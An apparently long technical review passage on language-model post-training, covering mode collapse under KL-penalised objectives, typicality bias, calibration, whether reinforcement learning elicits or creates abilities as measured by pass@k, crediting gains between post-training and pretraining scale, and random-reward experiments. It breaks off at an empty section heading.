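The KL-penalised objective should cause some narrowing even if training works perfectly, because its closed-form optimum multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by e^(gap in reward / β). Kirk and colleagues used a β of 0.05. Suppose the reference model writes two summaries equally often and one scores 0.1 higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would choose that summary 52.5% of the time, but the optimal model writes it 88% of the time. DPO has the same optimum, so it should exaggerate slight preferences in the same way.

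Weaker tuning can increase variety. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the reference model has an entropy of 0.90 nats. Tuning with β = 1 raises the entropy to 1.09, because the better answers were rare and become more common. With β = 0.5, the entropy falls to 0.81 because C gets most of the probability.

Equal rewards don't produce equal probabilities either. If a checking program accepts two solutions and the reference model writes one of them 100 times as often as the other, the optimal policy keeps that ratio at every penalty strength β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for correct answers, cause collapse whatever the optimisation algorithm. Their remedy, MARA, changes the target distribution so that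 it covers many good answers.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to reward maximisation itself and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that rare successes count for more. On both accounts, the collapse comes from the objective, regardless of who supplied the reward.

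### Typicality bias

Human raters can make the narrowing worse by preferring text that feels familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* calls this preference "typicality bias", explains it using established findings in cognitive psychology, and reports it in preference datasets. Raters tend to pick the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026).

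Suppose three equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the raters' bias adds half the logarithm of that probability to each joke's reward. At β = 0.5, the optimal probabilities are the squares of these, rescaled to sum to 100%, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%. More comparisons or a better reward model would not remove the bias, because it is in the choices people made.

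DPO and best-of-n pick up this bias from the same comparisons, so it comes from the preference data. Replacing the raters with an AI judge may not remove it, since a language model could also favour text to which it assigns high probability.

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes restoring variety by prompting the model to state a probability distribution over answers instead of giving one answer. This doesn't require retraining, so any variety it recovers must still have been in the tuned model.

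### Stage by stage in open models

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured variety after each step of a controlled pipeline. SFT and reward-based tuning affected the variety of next-token predictions differently from the variety of finished texts, which supports Gwern's point that the two need to be measured separately.

More recently, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety at each stage of post-training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. The table shows the change in embedding variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

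| Stage | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

Think lost most of its variety during SFT on answers written mainly by two teacher models. Instruct's SFT stage started from the narrowed Think model and used answers from more sources. This stage recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety, so SFT can widen a model's output as well as narrow it. DPO then removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, but Instruct also had more left. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

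Versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its variety on average. They also improved much less. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think, and their stories were no better than the base model's.

The results also support Gwern's objection. On a story-writing task, Think's wording was more varied than the base model's (0.80 versus 0.23 on a score for distinct word sequences), but its stories varied less in meaning (0.20 versus 0.54). Judges still preferred Think's stories more than 97% of the time, which helps explain why developers accept the loss. Even training methods designed to preserve variety may not prevent this loss. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories from models trained with such methods converged on similar emotional arcs and openings.

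Some of the lost variety is in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, about 60% on maths and 83% on instructions with checkable constraints.

An earlier model, OLMo 2 7B, shows a similar pattern on a different measure. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) had another language model read ten answers to the same prompt and measured how surprising the last one was given the first nine, with a correction for incoherent text. On general instructions, the score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after training with verifiable rewards. About three quarters of the drop came at SFT. Part of that comes from the switch from continuing web text to answering as an assistant, which any useful chat model has to make.

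SFT's effect on variety depends heavily on the data and the length of training. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), continued SFT cut token entropy from 0.281 to 0.024. But on competition maths, *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found more token-level variety after SFT than in the base model, and less after reinforcement learning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. It also cites researchers who traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

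Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct each lost about two thirds of the base model's variety without RLHF from human raters, so most of the loss is not specific to RLHF. The best candidate for an effect specific to RLHF comes from Kirk and colleagues, who found that outputs for different posts became slightly more alike after PPO but not after best-of-16. They did not test an AI judge or DPO, so even this effect may come from reinforcement learning in general, or from any method that trains on preferences.

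### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so answers it gives a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages calibration because the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. Text-davinci-002 failed the dice prompt, which was a simple test of calibration.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains the best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration. It plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy before and after post-training, and the two matched much less closely afterwards. The plot compares only the start and end of post-training, so it can't show which step made calibration worse. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* also warns that RLHF can shift too much probability to the more likely answers.

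Theory suggests that any reward for correct answers can reduce variety and calibration. Suppose that, on a group of questions, a calibrated model gives one answer 70% and an alternative 30%, and cannot distinguish the questions it gets wrong from the rest. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the likelier answer earns 0.7 on average and the alternative 0.3. At β = 0.1, the optimum raises the likelier answer to 99%, although it is still right only 70% of the time. Always giving that answer earns the most reward, but the probabilities no longer express uncertainty. The effect would be the same whether the reward came from a checking program or human raters. SFT on the correct answers would keep the 70%, provided the model did not memorise them.

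Many developers estimate confidence by sampling several answers and checking how often they agree, and loss of variety makes this less informative too. In tests by Karouzos and colleagues, taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy on the school maths problems by 24 points for the base model but only 0.4 for Think, because Think's answers were nearly all the same. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate, including the base model. Some of this false confidence therefore existed before any post-training.

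## Whether post-training creates abilities or brings out existing ones

If choosing the most common of a base model's answers to each problem raises its maths score by 24 points, the model can solve more problems than a single answer shows. A tuned model may therefore score higher mainly because it more often gives correct answers that the base model could already give. Researchers call this elicitation, as distinct from creation, which gives the model an ability it didn't have.

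Li and Liu define eliciting and creating a capability in terms of accessible support, which is everything a model can produce within set limits on sampling, search and how far training may move it from its starting point. Post-training elicits a capability if it makes something in this set more reliable, and creates one if it adds something to the set.

A base model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so almost no ability would count as new under the simpler definition that requires a probability of exactly zero. Suppose a correct proof is 1,000 tokens long and the base model gives each token a 50% chance. The whole proof then has a probability of about one in 10^301, which is above zero but too small for anyone to ever sample it.

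A finite budget of attempts makes the definition usable, but the result then depends on the size of the budget. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts have a 1% chance of including a solution and 30,000 attempts have a 95% chance. Training that makes the solution routine counts as creation on the smaller budget and as elicitation on the larger one, so a claim that training created an ability means little without a stated budget. Failure to find a solution is also weak evidence that the model can't produce one, since even 1,024 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

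A model can find some rare solutions by making enough attempts. Others lie behind what Li and Liu call barriers, because they require several unlikely steps in a row. Suppose a task has four steps and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. It will finish the task once in 100 million attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward for finishing. If developers reward the separate steps until each succeeds 90% of the time, the model will finish the task in 66% of its attempts. Training can therefore enable a model to do a new task just by making existing behaviour more likely.

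### Early evidence for elicitation

In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The resulting model, LIMA, answered a wide range of requests well. They argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Other researchers soon got similar answers from untuned models by putting a few example exchanges in the prompt.

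LIMA's thousand training examples can't teach a model much history or chemistry, so its results were good evidence that chat training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. Li and Liu likewise think the base model already readily produces much of the instruction following, formatting and style seen after training. If so, RLHF would mostly elicit existing behaviour in a chatbot. But LIMA's training was short and used no reward, so it couldn't show what long reinforcement learning on hard problems might add.

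### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers usually test for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a model's score is the average over all the problems in a test. Suppose a test has ten problems. A base model can solve eight of them, each with a 5% chance per attempt. A tuned model can solve only six, but each with a 90% chance.

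| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 54% |
| 10 | 32% | 60% |
| 28 | 61% | 60% |
| 100 | 80% | 60% |

The tuned model is the better choice for anyone who needs a single good answer. But the base model can solve two problems that the tuned model can't, an advantage that appears in the table only at 28 or more attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same crossover in real models. For maths, it compared Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR. The trained models were well ahead with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one maths benchmark, the largest base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American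 maths competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Tests in coding and visual reasoning gave similar results, though the starting models there had already had some tuning.

Yue and colleagues also tracked one GRPO run on Qwen 2.5 7B as training continued. The figures are percentages of problems solved, and the Omni-MATH problems were not in the training data.

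| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in the model's success rate with one attempt came in the first 150 steps, when its success rate with 256 attempts hardly fell. Further training brought small gains with one attempt and larger losses with 256. The run supports the claim that RLVR didn't extend the range of problems the model could solve, but it doesn't show that RLVR must narrow that range from the start.

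The proposed explanation is that the base model determines which answers a model can try during training. In a game such as Go, a program can start from random moves and still find good ones. Random text is nearly always nonsense, so a language model has to start from the answers pretraining made likely. Answers far from those tend to fail, and training then makes them even less likely. Distillation avoids this limit because the solutions come from another model. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1 scored well above its base model however many attempts Yue and colleagues allowed.

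*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the likeliest token, but got right after RLVR. The base model could already solve all 29 within 64 samples, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt.

### Better sampling without training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes likely solutions more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by drawing whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability under the base model, which strongly favours answers that were already likely.

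Lowering the temperature looks similar but works on one token at a time. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. One opening leads to a single solution with a probability of 44%, and the other leads to two solutions with probabilities of 28% each. Squaring the probabilities of the openings favours the second by 62% to 38%, whereas squaring the probabilities of the complete solutions favours the first by 55% to 45%. Karan and Du's method can therefore avoid an opening that is more likely but leads only to less likely solutions.

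Nobody can calculate these powers for every possible text, so the method approximates them. The model writes part of an answer, then a program picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. The program keeps or discards the new version, depending mainly on how probable it is compared with the old one. The method needs no reward, checker or training data. The scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are the percentages of problems it got right when giving one answer per problem.

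| Method | Maths (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO trained on maths | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Sampling the base model at low temperature alone produced two thirds of GRPO's gain in maths. Comparing a trained model with a normally sampled base model can therefore make training look much more powerful than it is.

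The result is good evidence that training brings out existing abilities, for this model and these tests. Training is still useful, because the method generates almost nine times as many tokens per answer and can't help when the base model's most likely answer is wrong, whereas a reward can favour an unlikely answer that is right. With another model, Phi-3.5-mini, the method beat GRPO by 60 points in coding, but the comparison is not very informative because that GRPO run had made the model worse at coding than it was before training.

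### Lucky guesses

A model can reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. A base model whose answers vary more than a tuned model's could therefore narrow the gap between them through luck.

Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. In a set of school maths problems, each model had 25 of these. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. For AIME, they first removed 12 problems whose answers a model could guess without working them out. The base model had sound solutions for five of the six remaining hard problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six.

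These samples are small, but they suggest that luck isn't the main explanation. Luck is an even less likely explanation in coding, where a program has to pass every test. Researchers still need checks like these when they allow thousands of attempts, but few studies include them.

### Prolonged training

RLVR might discover more if it ran for longer and on more varied problems. NVIDIA's ProRL method is the best-known attempt at this. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems in maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Whenever progress stalled or training became unstable, the team replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the trained model, so the KL penalty no longer pulled the model back towards its original state.

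Single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in maths and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from formatting. The starting model put its answers in a box, as is usual in maths datasets, instead of using the marker specified in the instructions, so it failed even simple arithmetic. On harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made no real progress. Single-attempt scores also can't show whether training created an ability or brought out an existing one.

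Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the released ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. Four of them had also worked on *Scaling Up RL*. Across 3,404 problems, the second version of the model solved 48 that its starting model did not, and failed on 175 that the starting model solved.

Chance accounts for some of this. A model that solves a problem once in 4,096 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all of the next 4,096. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so the large surplus of losses is probably real.

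The results on individual puzzles are more informative than the totals. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of the problems at the first attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Training therefore brought out an existing ability, which is still very useful because few users would generate and check 2,048 answers. On a leg-counting puzzle, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30%, compared with 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. These three are the best evidence that post-training creates abilities. The evidence from maths is weaker, since the model gained only nine problems there.

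On AIME 2024, the starting model reached 93.3% with 8,192 attempts per problem, and the first version of ProRL reached 83.3%. This result adds little evidence, because the difference is only three problems out of 30 and random guessing would find almost any AIME answer in that many attempts.

The starting model had also been distilled from DeepSeek R1, so it was not a true base model. It had already been trained on a much stronger model's reasoning, which may have left less for it to learn through reinforcement learning.

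### Learning to combine skills

Nobody knows everything in a commercial base model's pretraining data, so it is hard to show that an ability is new. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing the skills. They first taught a model made-up functions that transform strings of text, one function at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that required applying one function to the result of another.

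The model learned to combine the functions, including in combinations left out of training. The skill also carried over to a second task, where the model could already perform the separate operations but had not been trained with reinforcement learning to combine them. Yuan and colleagues saw neither result after next-token training on the same data. According to a summary posted with the paper, the trained model's lead in pass@k could shrink on easy problems but grew much larger on difficult ones. Averaging over a benchmark of mostly easy problems could hide this difference.

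Two other studies support the idea that reinforcement learning can build new combinations of skills. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used a small model whose pretraining data was fully known. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on the number game Countdown could handle more numbers than they had seen in training, as well as calculations with new structures. The models remained unreliable on some of the more lopsided structures.

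But reinforcement learning doesn't always teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned pairs of maths skills separately, often reaching more than 69% on each, and then mostly failed on problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended the skill of combining parts to problems with three to five parts when SFT had included some two-part problems. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model could do every part separately. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

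### Reinforcement learning on an unfinished base model

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, also controlled the model's pretraining data. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and applied GRPO, SFT or both to each copy. On the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised accuracy on school maths problems from about 2% to 18%. However, some runs on the earliest copies failed, and the reported scores exclude them.

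GRPO on an untuned copy of the model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, SFT raised pass@32 substantially, and GRPO then lowered pass@32 slightly while still improving pass@1. Bansal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning itself can widen what a model can do, and that the narrowing others found comes from the SFT before it.

That conclusion is probably too broad. Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their maths experiments, and their trained models still fell behind. One possible reason for the difference is that the Qwen base models were trained on many worked solutions late in pretraining, which could have much the same effect as SFT.

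A more basic problem is that 32 attempts may be too few. If the base model in the ten-problem example had a 2% chance per attempt instead of 5%, it would overtake the tuned model only at 69 attempts. A test that stopped at 32 would show the tuned model ahead throughout. Bansal and colleagues did show that post-training created abilities within a budget of 32 attempts, but Yue and colleagues often found that the base model overtook the tuned one after more attempts than that.

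### Three states of a base model

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that these results conflict because the base models were in different states. Qu proposes two measurements before reinforcement learning begins. One is how often the model finds a complete solution when it has many attempts. The other is how reliably it performs each step when the prompt names the step and supplies the input. Together they give three regimes:

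| Regime | Separate steps | Complete solutions | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Reliable | Within reach | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Composition-limited | Reliable | Rare or absent | Examples of combined steps, easier problems first, or rewards for partial progress |
| Acquisition-limited | Missing or unreliable | Rare or absent | SFT, distillation or mid-training on the missing skills |

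On this view, Yue and colleagues mostly studied amplification, while Yuan and colleagues studied a composition-limited model.

Qu tested the idea with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. F turns 48213 into 82134, and G turns that into 12134. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu gave three small models different amounts of supervised training, then trained them all with the same GRPO procedure, rewarding only completely correct solutions. The table shows the percentage of new problems solved within 64 attempts, before and after GRPO.

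| Supervised training | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 mixed sequences | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 3 → 38 | 2 → 24 | 9 → 55 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 18 → 48 | 63 → 99 | 7 → 32 |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 89 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 53 → 97 |

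Models that had learned F and G separately performed each one almost perfectly, but none solved any new problems in 64 attempts. GRPO then did not improve the two Qwen models, while Gemma reached 50%. Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before GRPO began. Those few successes were apparently enough to get learning started. Similar chance successes could explain why models learned to combine skills from scratch in Yuan and colleagues' experiments but not in *Select and Improve*.

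Measuring the steps separately turned out to be less useful. Models trained on F and 300 mixed sequences almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, so the framework would have classed them as acquisition-limited. Yet they used G correctly inside some sequences, and GRPO improved them a great deal. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring separate steps predicts anything beyond what complete solutions predict.

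Almost by definition, training with a pass-or-fail reward can't learn from problems on which every attempt fails. But in Qu's experiments, where models could initially solve between 2% and 9% of problems in 64 attempts, GRPO raised this to between 24% and 55%. Judged by what the models could solve in 64 attempts, reinforcement learning created an ability from a few successes. Qu tested only tiny models on an artificial task, so we don't yet know how many successes a large model would need on real problems.

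### The method or the base model

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm seems to matter least. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with six different algorithms. The trained models solved between 23.8% and 28.1% of the new Omni-MATH problems with one attempt, and between 67.0% and 69.7% with 256 attempts. The base model solved 69.1% with 256 attempts.

The results of reinforcement learning depend heavily on the base model. Bansal and colleagues tested GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and found that model copies with higher pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) before GRPO generally scored higher after it as well. On harder maths problems, GRPO on the original 1-billion-parameter model did worse than supervised fine-tuning. A model four times as large started from a higher score but gained no more from GRPO. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly maths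 and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining made the gain substantially larger. Some developers now measure pass@k on base models for this reason. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports using it with many samples on hard problems, where a base model may succeed only occasionally and often makes formatting errors.

The method still matters when it brings in information from outside the model. Wu and colleagues trained one Qwen model on the same maths dataset with SFT and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On one benchmark, DAPO led by 40.8% to 36.0% with one attempt, but SFT led by 66.9% to 55.2% with 256 attempts. SFT trained the model on worked solutions, whereas DAPO used only the model's own attempts and their rewards. Bansal and colleagues found that the number of solutions also matters. On school maths with 8 or 32 attempts, SFT was no better than GRPO when it used one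 solution per problem, but it was better when it used about 23.

A developer choosing a method should therefore first check whether the base model ever succeeds at the task. If it does, reinforcement learning can make it succeed consistently. If it doesn't, worked solutions or easier problems are a better start. Training on combined tasks also seems safer than training each skill separately, since *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while practice on separate skills improved combined tasks less reliably.

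None of these experiments used rewards learned from human comparisons, but RLHF also trains on the model's own answers, so the base model should limit it in much the same way. RLHF may have one advantage on problems the model never solves. A checking program gives every failed proof zero, but a reward model can score one failed proof above another, which could guide training towards a correct one. This would work only if the people who made the comparisons could recognise which failed proof was closer to being right.

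## How to separate post-training from pretraining scale

Because the results of post-training depend so much on the base model, it is hard to tell which of the two made a new chatbot better than the last one. The new one usually has a different base model, different data and a different post-training recipe, and it often generates more reasoning before it answers, so its score reflects all of these changes at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had this problem when it compared reasoning models with earlier ones, because heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and more computation at answer time had all arrived within the same few months.

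### Three experimental designs

The simplest method is to tune one base model with several recipes. Most experiments on DPO, PPO and SFT work this way. They show which recipe is better for that base model, but the ranking may not carry over to another. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, PPO beat online DPO with Llama and lost to it with Qwen, using the same reward model.

A developer can also apply the same post-training recipe to several base models that differ only in pretraining compute. This shows what scale adds when the tuning stays the same. It doesn't measure the value of the recipe, and settings chosen on the smallest model may work poorly on the largest.

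A crossed design applies every post-training recipe to every base model. It takes the most training runs, 20 for four recipes and five bases, but only this design can show whether a recipe works better on a stronger base.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used a crossed design for pretraining alone. They combined model recipes from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from different years, and trained small models at several compute budgets. The sum of a fixed effect for the recipe and a fixed effect for the data explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, so the two kinds of progress were mostly independent, though the same may not be true of post-training and pretraining scale.

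### A worked example

Suppose a developer has two base models, one trained with ten times the compute of the other, and tunes each model separately with an old recipe and a new one. The table gives benchmark scores in per cent.

| | Old recipe | New recipe | Gain from the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| Base with ten times the compute | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Gain from compute | 10 | 20 | |

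Replacing the old small model with the new large one raises the score by 35 points. If the developer counts the new post-training recipe first, the recipe gets credit for 15 points and scale for 20. If the developer counts scale first, scale gets 10 and the recipe gets 25. Both splits are arithmetically correct, but they differ because 10 of the 35 points appear only when the developer changes both, and those points go to whichever change is counted second.

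The difference remains when measured in odds instead of percentage points. The recipe multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.8 on the small base and by 3 on the large one.

Averaging the two orders credits post-training with 20 points and scale with 15. That is a reasonable convention, but a developer making a decision needs the cell of the table that matches their situation. A developer who already has the large base and is considering the new recipe should expect 25 points.

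With released models, outsiders usually see only the 40 and the 75. Those two numbers fit any division of the credit.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Points on a benchmark are hard to compare with money spent on pretraining. A compute-equivalent gain expresses an improvement as the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement:

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(points gained / points per tenfold increase in compute)

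In the example, the new recipe adds 15 points to the small base, while ten times the compute adds 10 points under the old recipe. The new recipe's gain is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^1.5, or about 32. Patel and Han report their results in this form. At their largest budget, six years of better data were worth 12.0 times the compute, and six years of better model recipes were worth 3.7 times.

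The conversion is only as good as the slope in the denominator, and here the slope depends on the recipe. Ten times the compute adds 10 points under the old recipe and 20 under the new one, so the same four scores give four different answers:

| | At 10 points per tenfold compute | At 20 points per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points on the small base | 32 times | 6 times |
| 25 points on the large base | 316 times | 18 times |

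For the small base, one column shows that the developer would need 32 times the compute to reach 55 with the old recipe. The other shows that about a sixth of the compute would be enough to score 40 with the new recipe. Both estimates assume that the slope continues beyond the models tested. Nobody in the example has trained a base with 32 times the small base's compute, let alone one 316 times larger than the large base.

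The slope of benchmark scores against pretraining compute is rarely constant. Models often score no better than chance until compute passes some threshold, and scores level off again near 100%. Where the slope is close to zero, a post-training gain of a few points converts to a very large multiple of pretraining compute.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found that a small amount of fine-tuning can lower the pretraining compute at which models begin to beat chance. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this threshold fell from about 1.3 × 10^22 operations to 5.6 × 10^20 after fine-tuning on 64,000 multiple-choice questions. The fine-tuning thus looks like a 23-fold increase in compute, though it can't have taught the models much of what 23 times as much pretraining would.

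For the same reason, the multiple applies only to the ability the test measures. For example, contractors preferred the outputs of the small InstructGPT to those of the far larger GPT-3, even though the small model contained less knowledge.

Multiples measured on small models may also shrink with scale. Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for large models because they have spare capacity. They add that a multiple understates the value of much of the research on model design, which mainly made very large training runs possible.

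### Practice on the test format

Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if some of the base models were trained on the kinds of questions in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. It differs from leaking the test because the model doesn't see the actual questions. Developers do it openly, by adding instruction data to pretraining, or indirectly, by choosing the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores.

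In one study, researchers tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. For the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked maths problems for GSM8K, both leads fell to half a point.

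The older models gained far more from this tuning, and some that had scored at chance improved by more than ten points. So the same post-training can look powerful on an old base model and nearly useless on a new one, simply because the new one had already trained on similar material during pretraining.

To check that format was the cause, the team reformatted two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. The usual scoring method picks the answer text to which the model assigns the highest probability, and old and new models did equally well on that measure. When the prompt listed the options and asked for a letter, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. On MMLU, which normally uses lettered options, removing them reduced the newer models' lead to less than one point.

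This is strong evidence that the newer models were better at multiple choice but didn't know much more. The maths result is less clear, because 600,000 worked solutions can teach both mathematics and a format. The older models may have caught up by learning mathematics that the newer ones had already learned.

### Random rewards

In 2025 Shao and colleagues found that rewards decided by coin toss raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the maths benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Such rewards should teach a model nothing, since they are as likely to favour a wrong answer as a right one. Correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points, so only about 8 points of that gain clearly need a correct reward. Without the coin-toss run, a researcher would have credited the whole gain to learning from correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the programs that check answers,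 reports both figures and adds that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with coin-toss rewards.

Shao and colleagues suspected that the cause was the GRPO algorithm's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction and a token starts at 90%, a 20% rise would take it to 108%. The upper limit therefore never applies, while the lower limit still restrains any fall. As a result, random updates favour whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen tends to set out its maths like computer code, which seems to help it.

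In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed instead that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", supplied the rest of the question about 2^24 and correctly answered 7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems on a benchmark released after the Qwen models.

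Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these problems, rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen's performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its arithmetic.

The memorisation is beyond reasonable doubt, but it may not fully explain why random rewards work. Long chains of arithmetic are a different kind of problem from those in MATH-500, as well as being new, so a habit that helps with worded problems may not help with them. *Checking the Checkers* also cites a study that found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family and attributed them to the strength of the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects contamination as an explanation because its own training problems come from none of the datasets that Qwen's developers list. That argument is weak,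 since the list may be incomplete and the concern is mainly about the test problems.

On any of these accounts, the base model already had the ability before training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to look for such dormant abilities. In one experiment, the prompts contained random tokens instead of maths problems, and the outcome depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the tokens. A training run with random rewards is therefore a useful control for any claim about what a model learned from a reward, especially alongside a second model family and a test newer than both models.

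### Unfair tests of the base model

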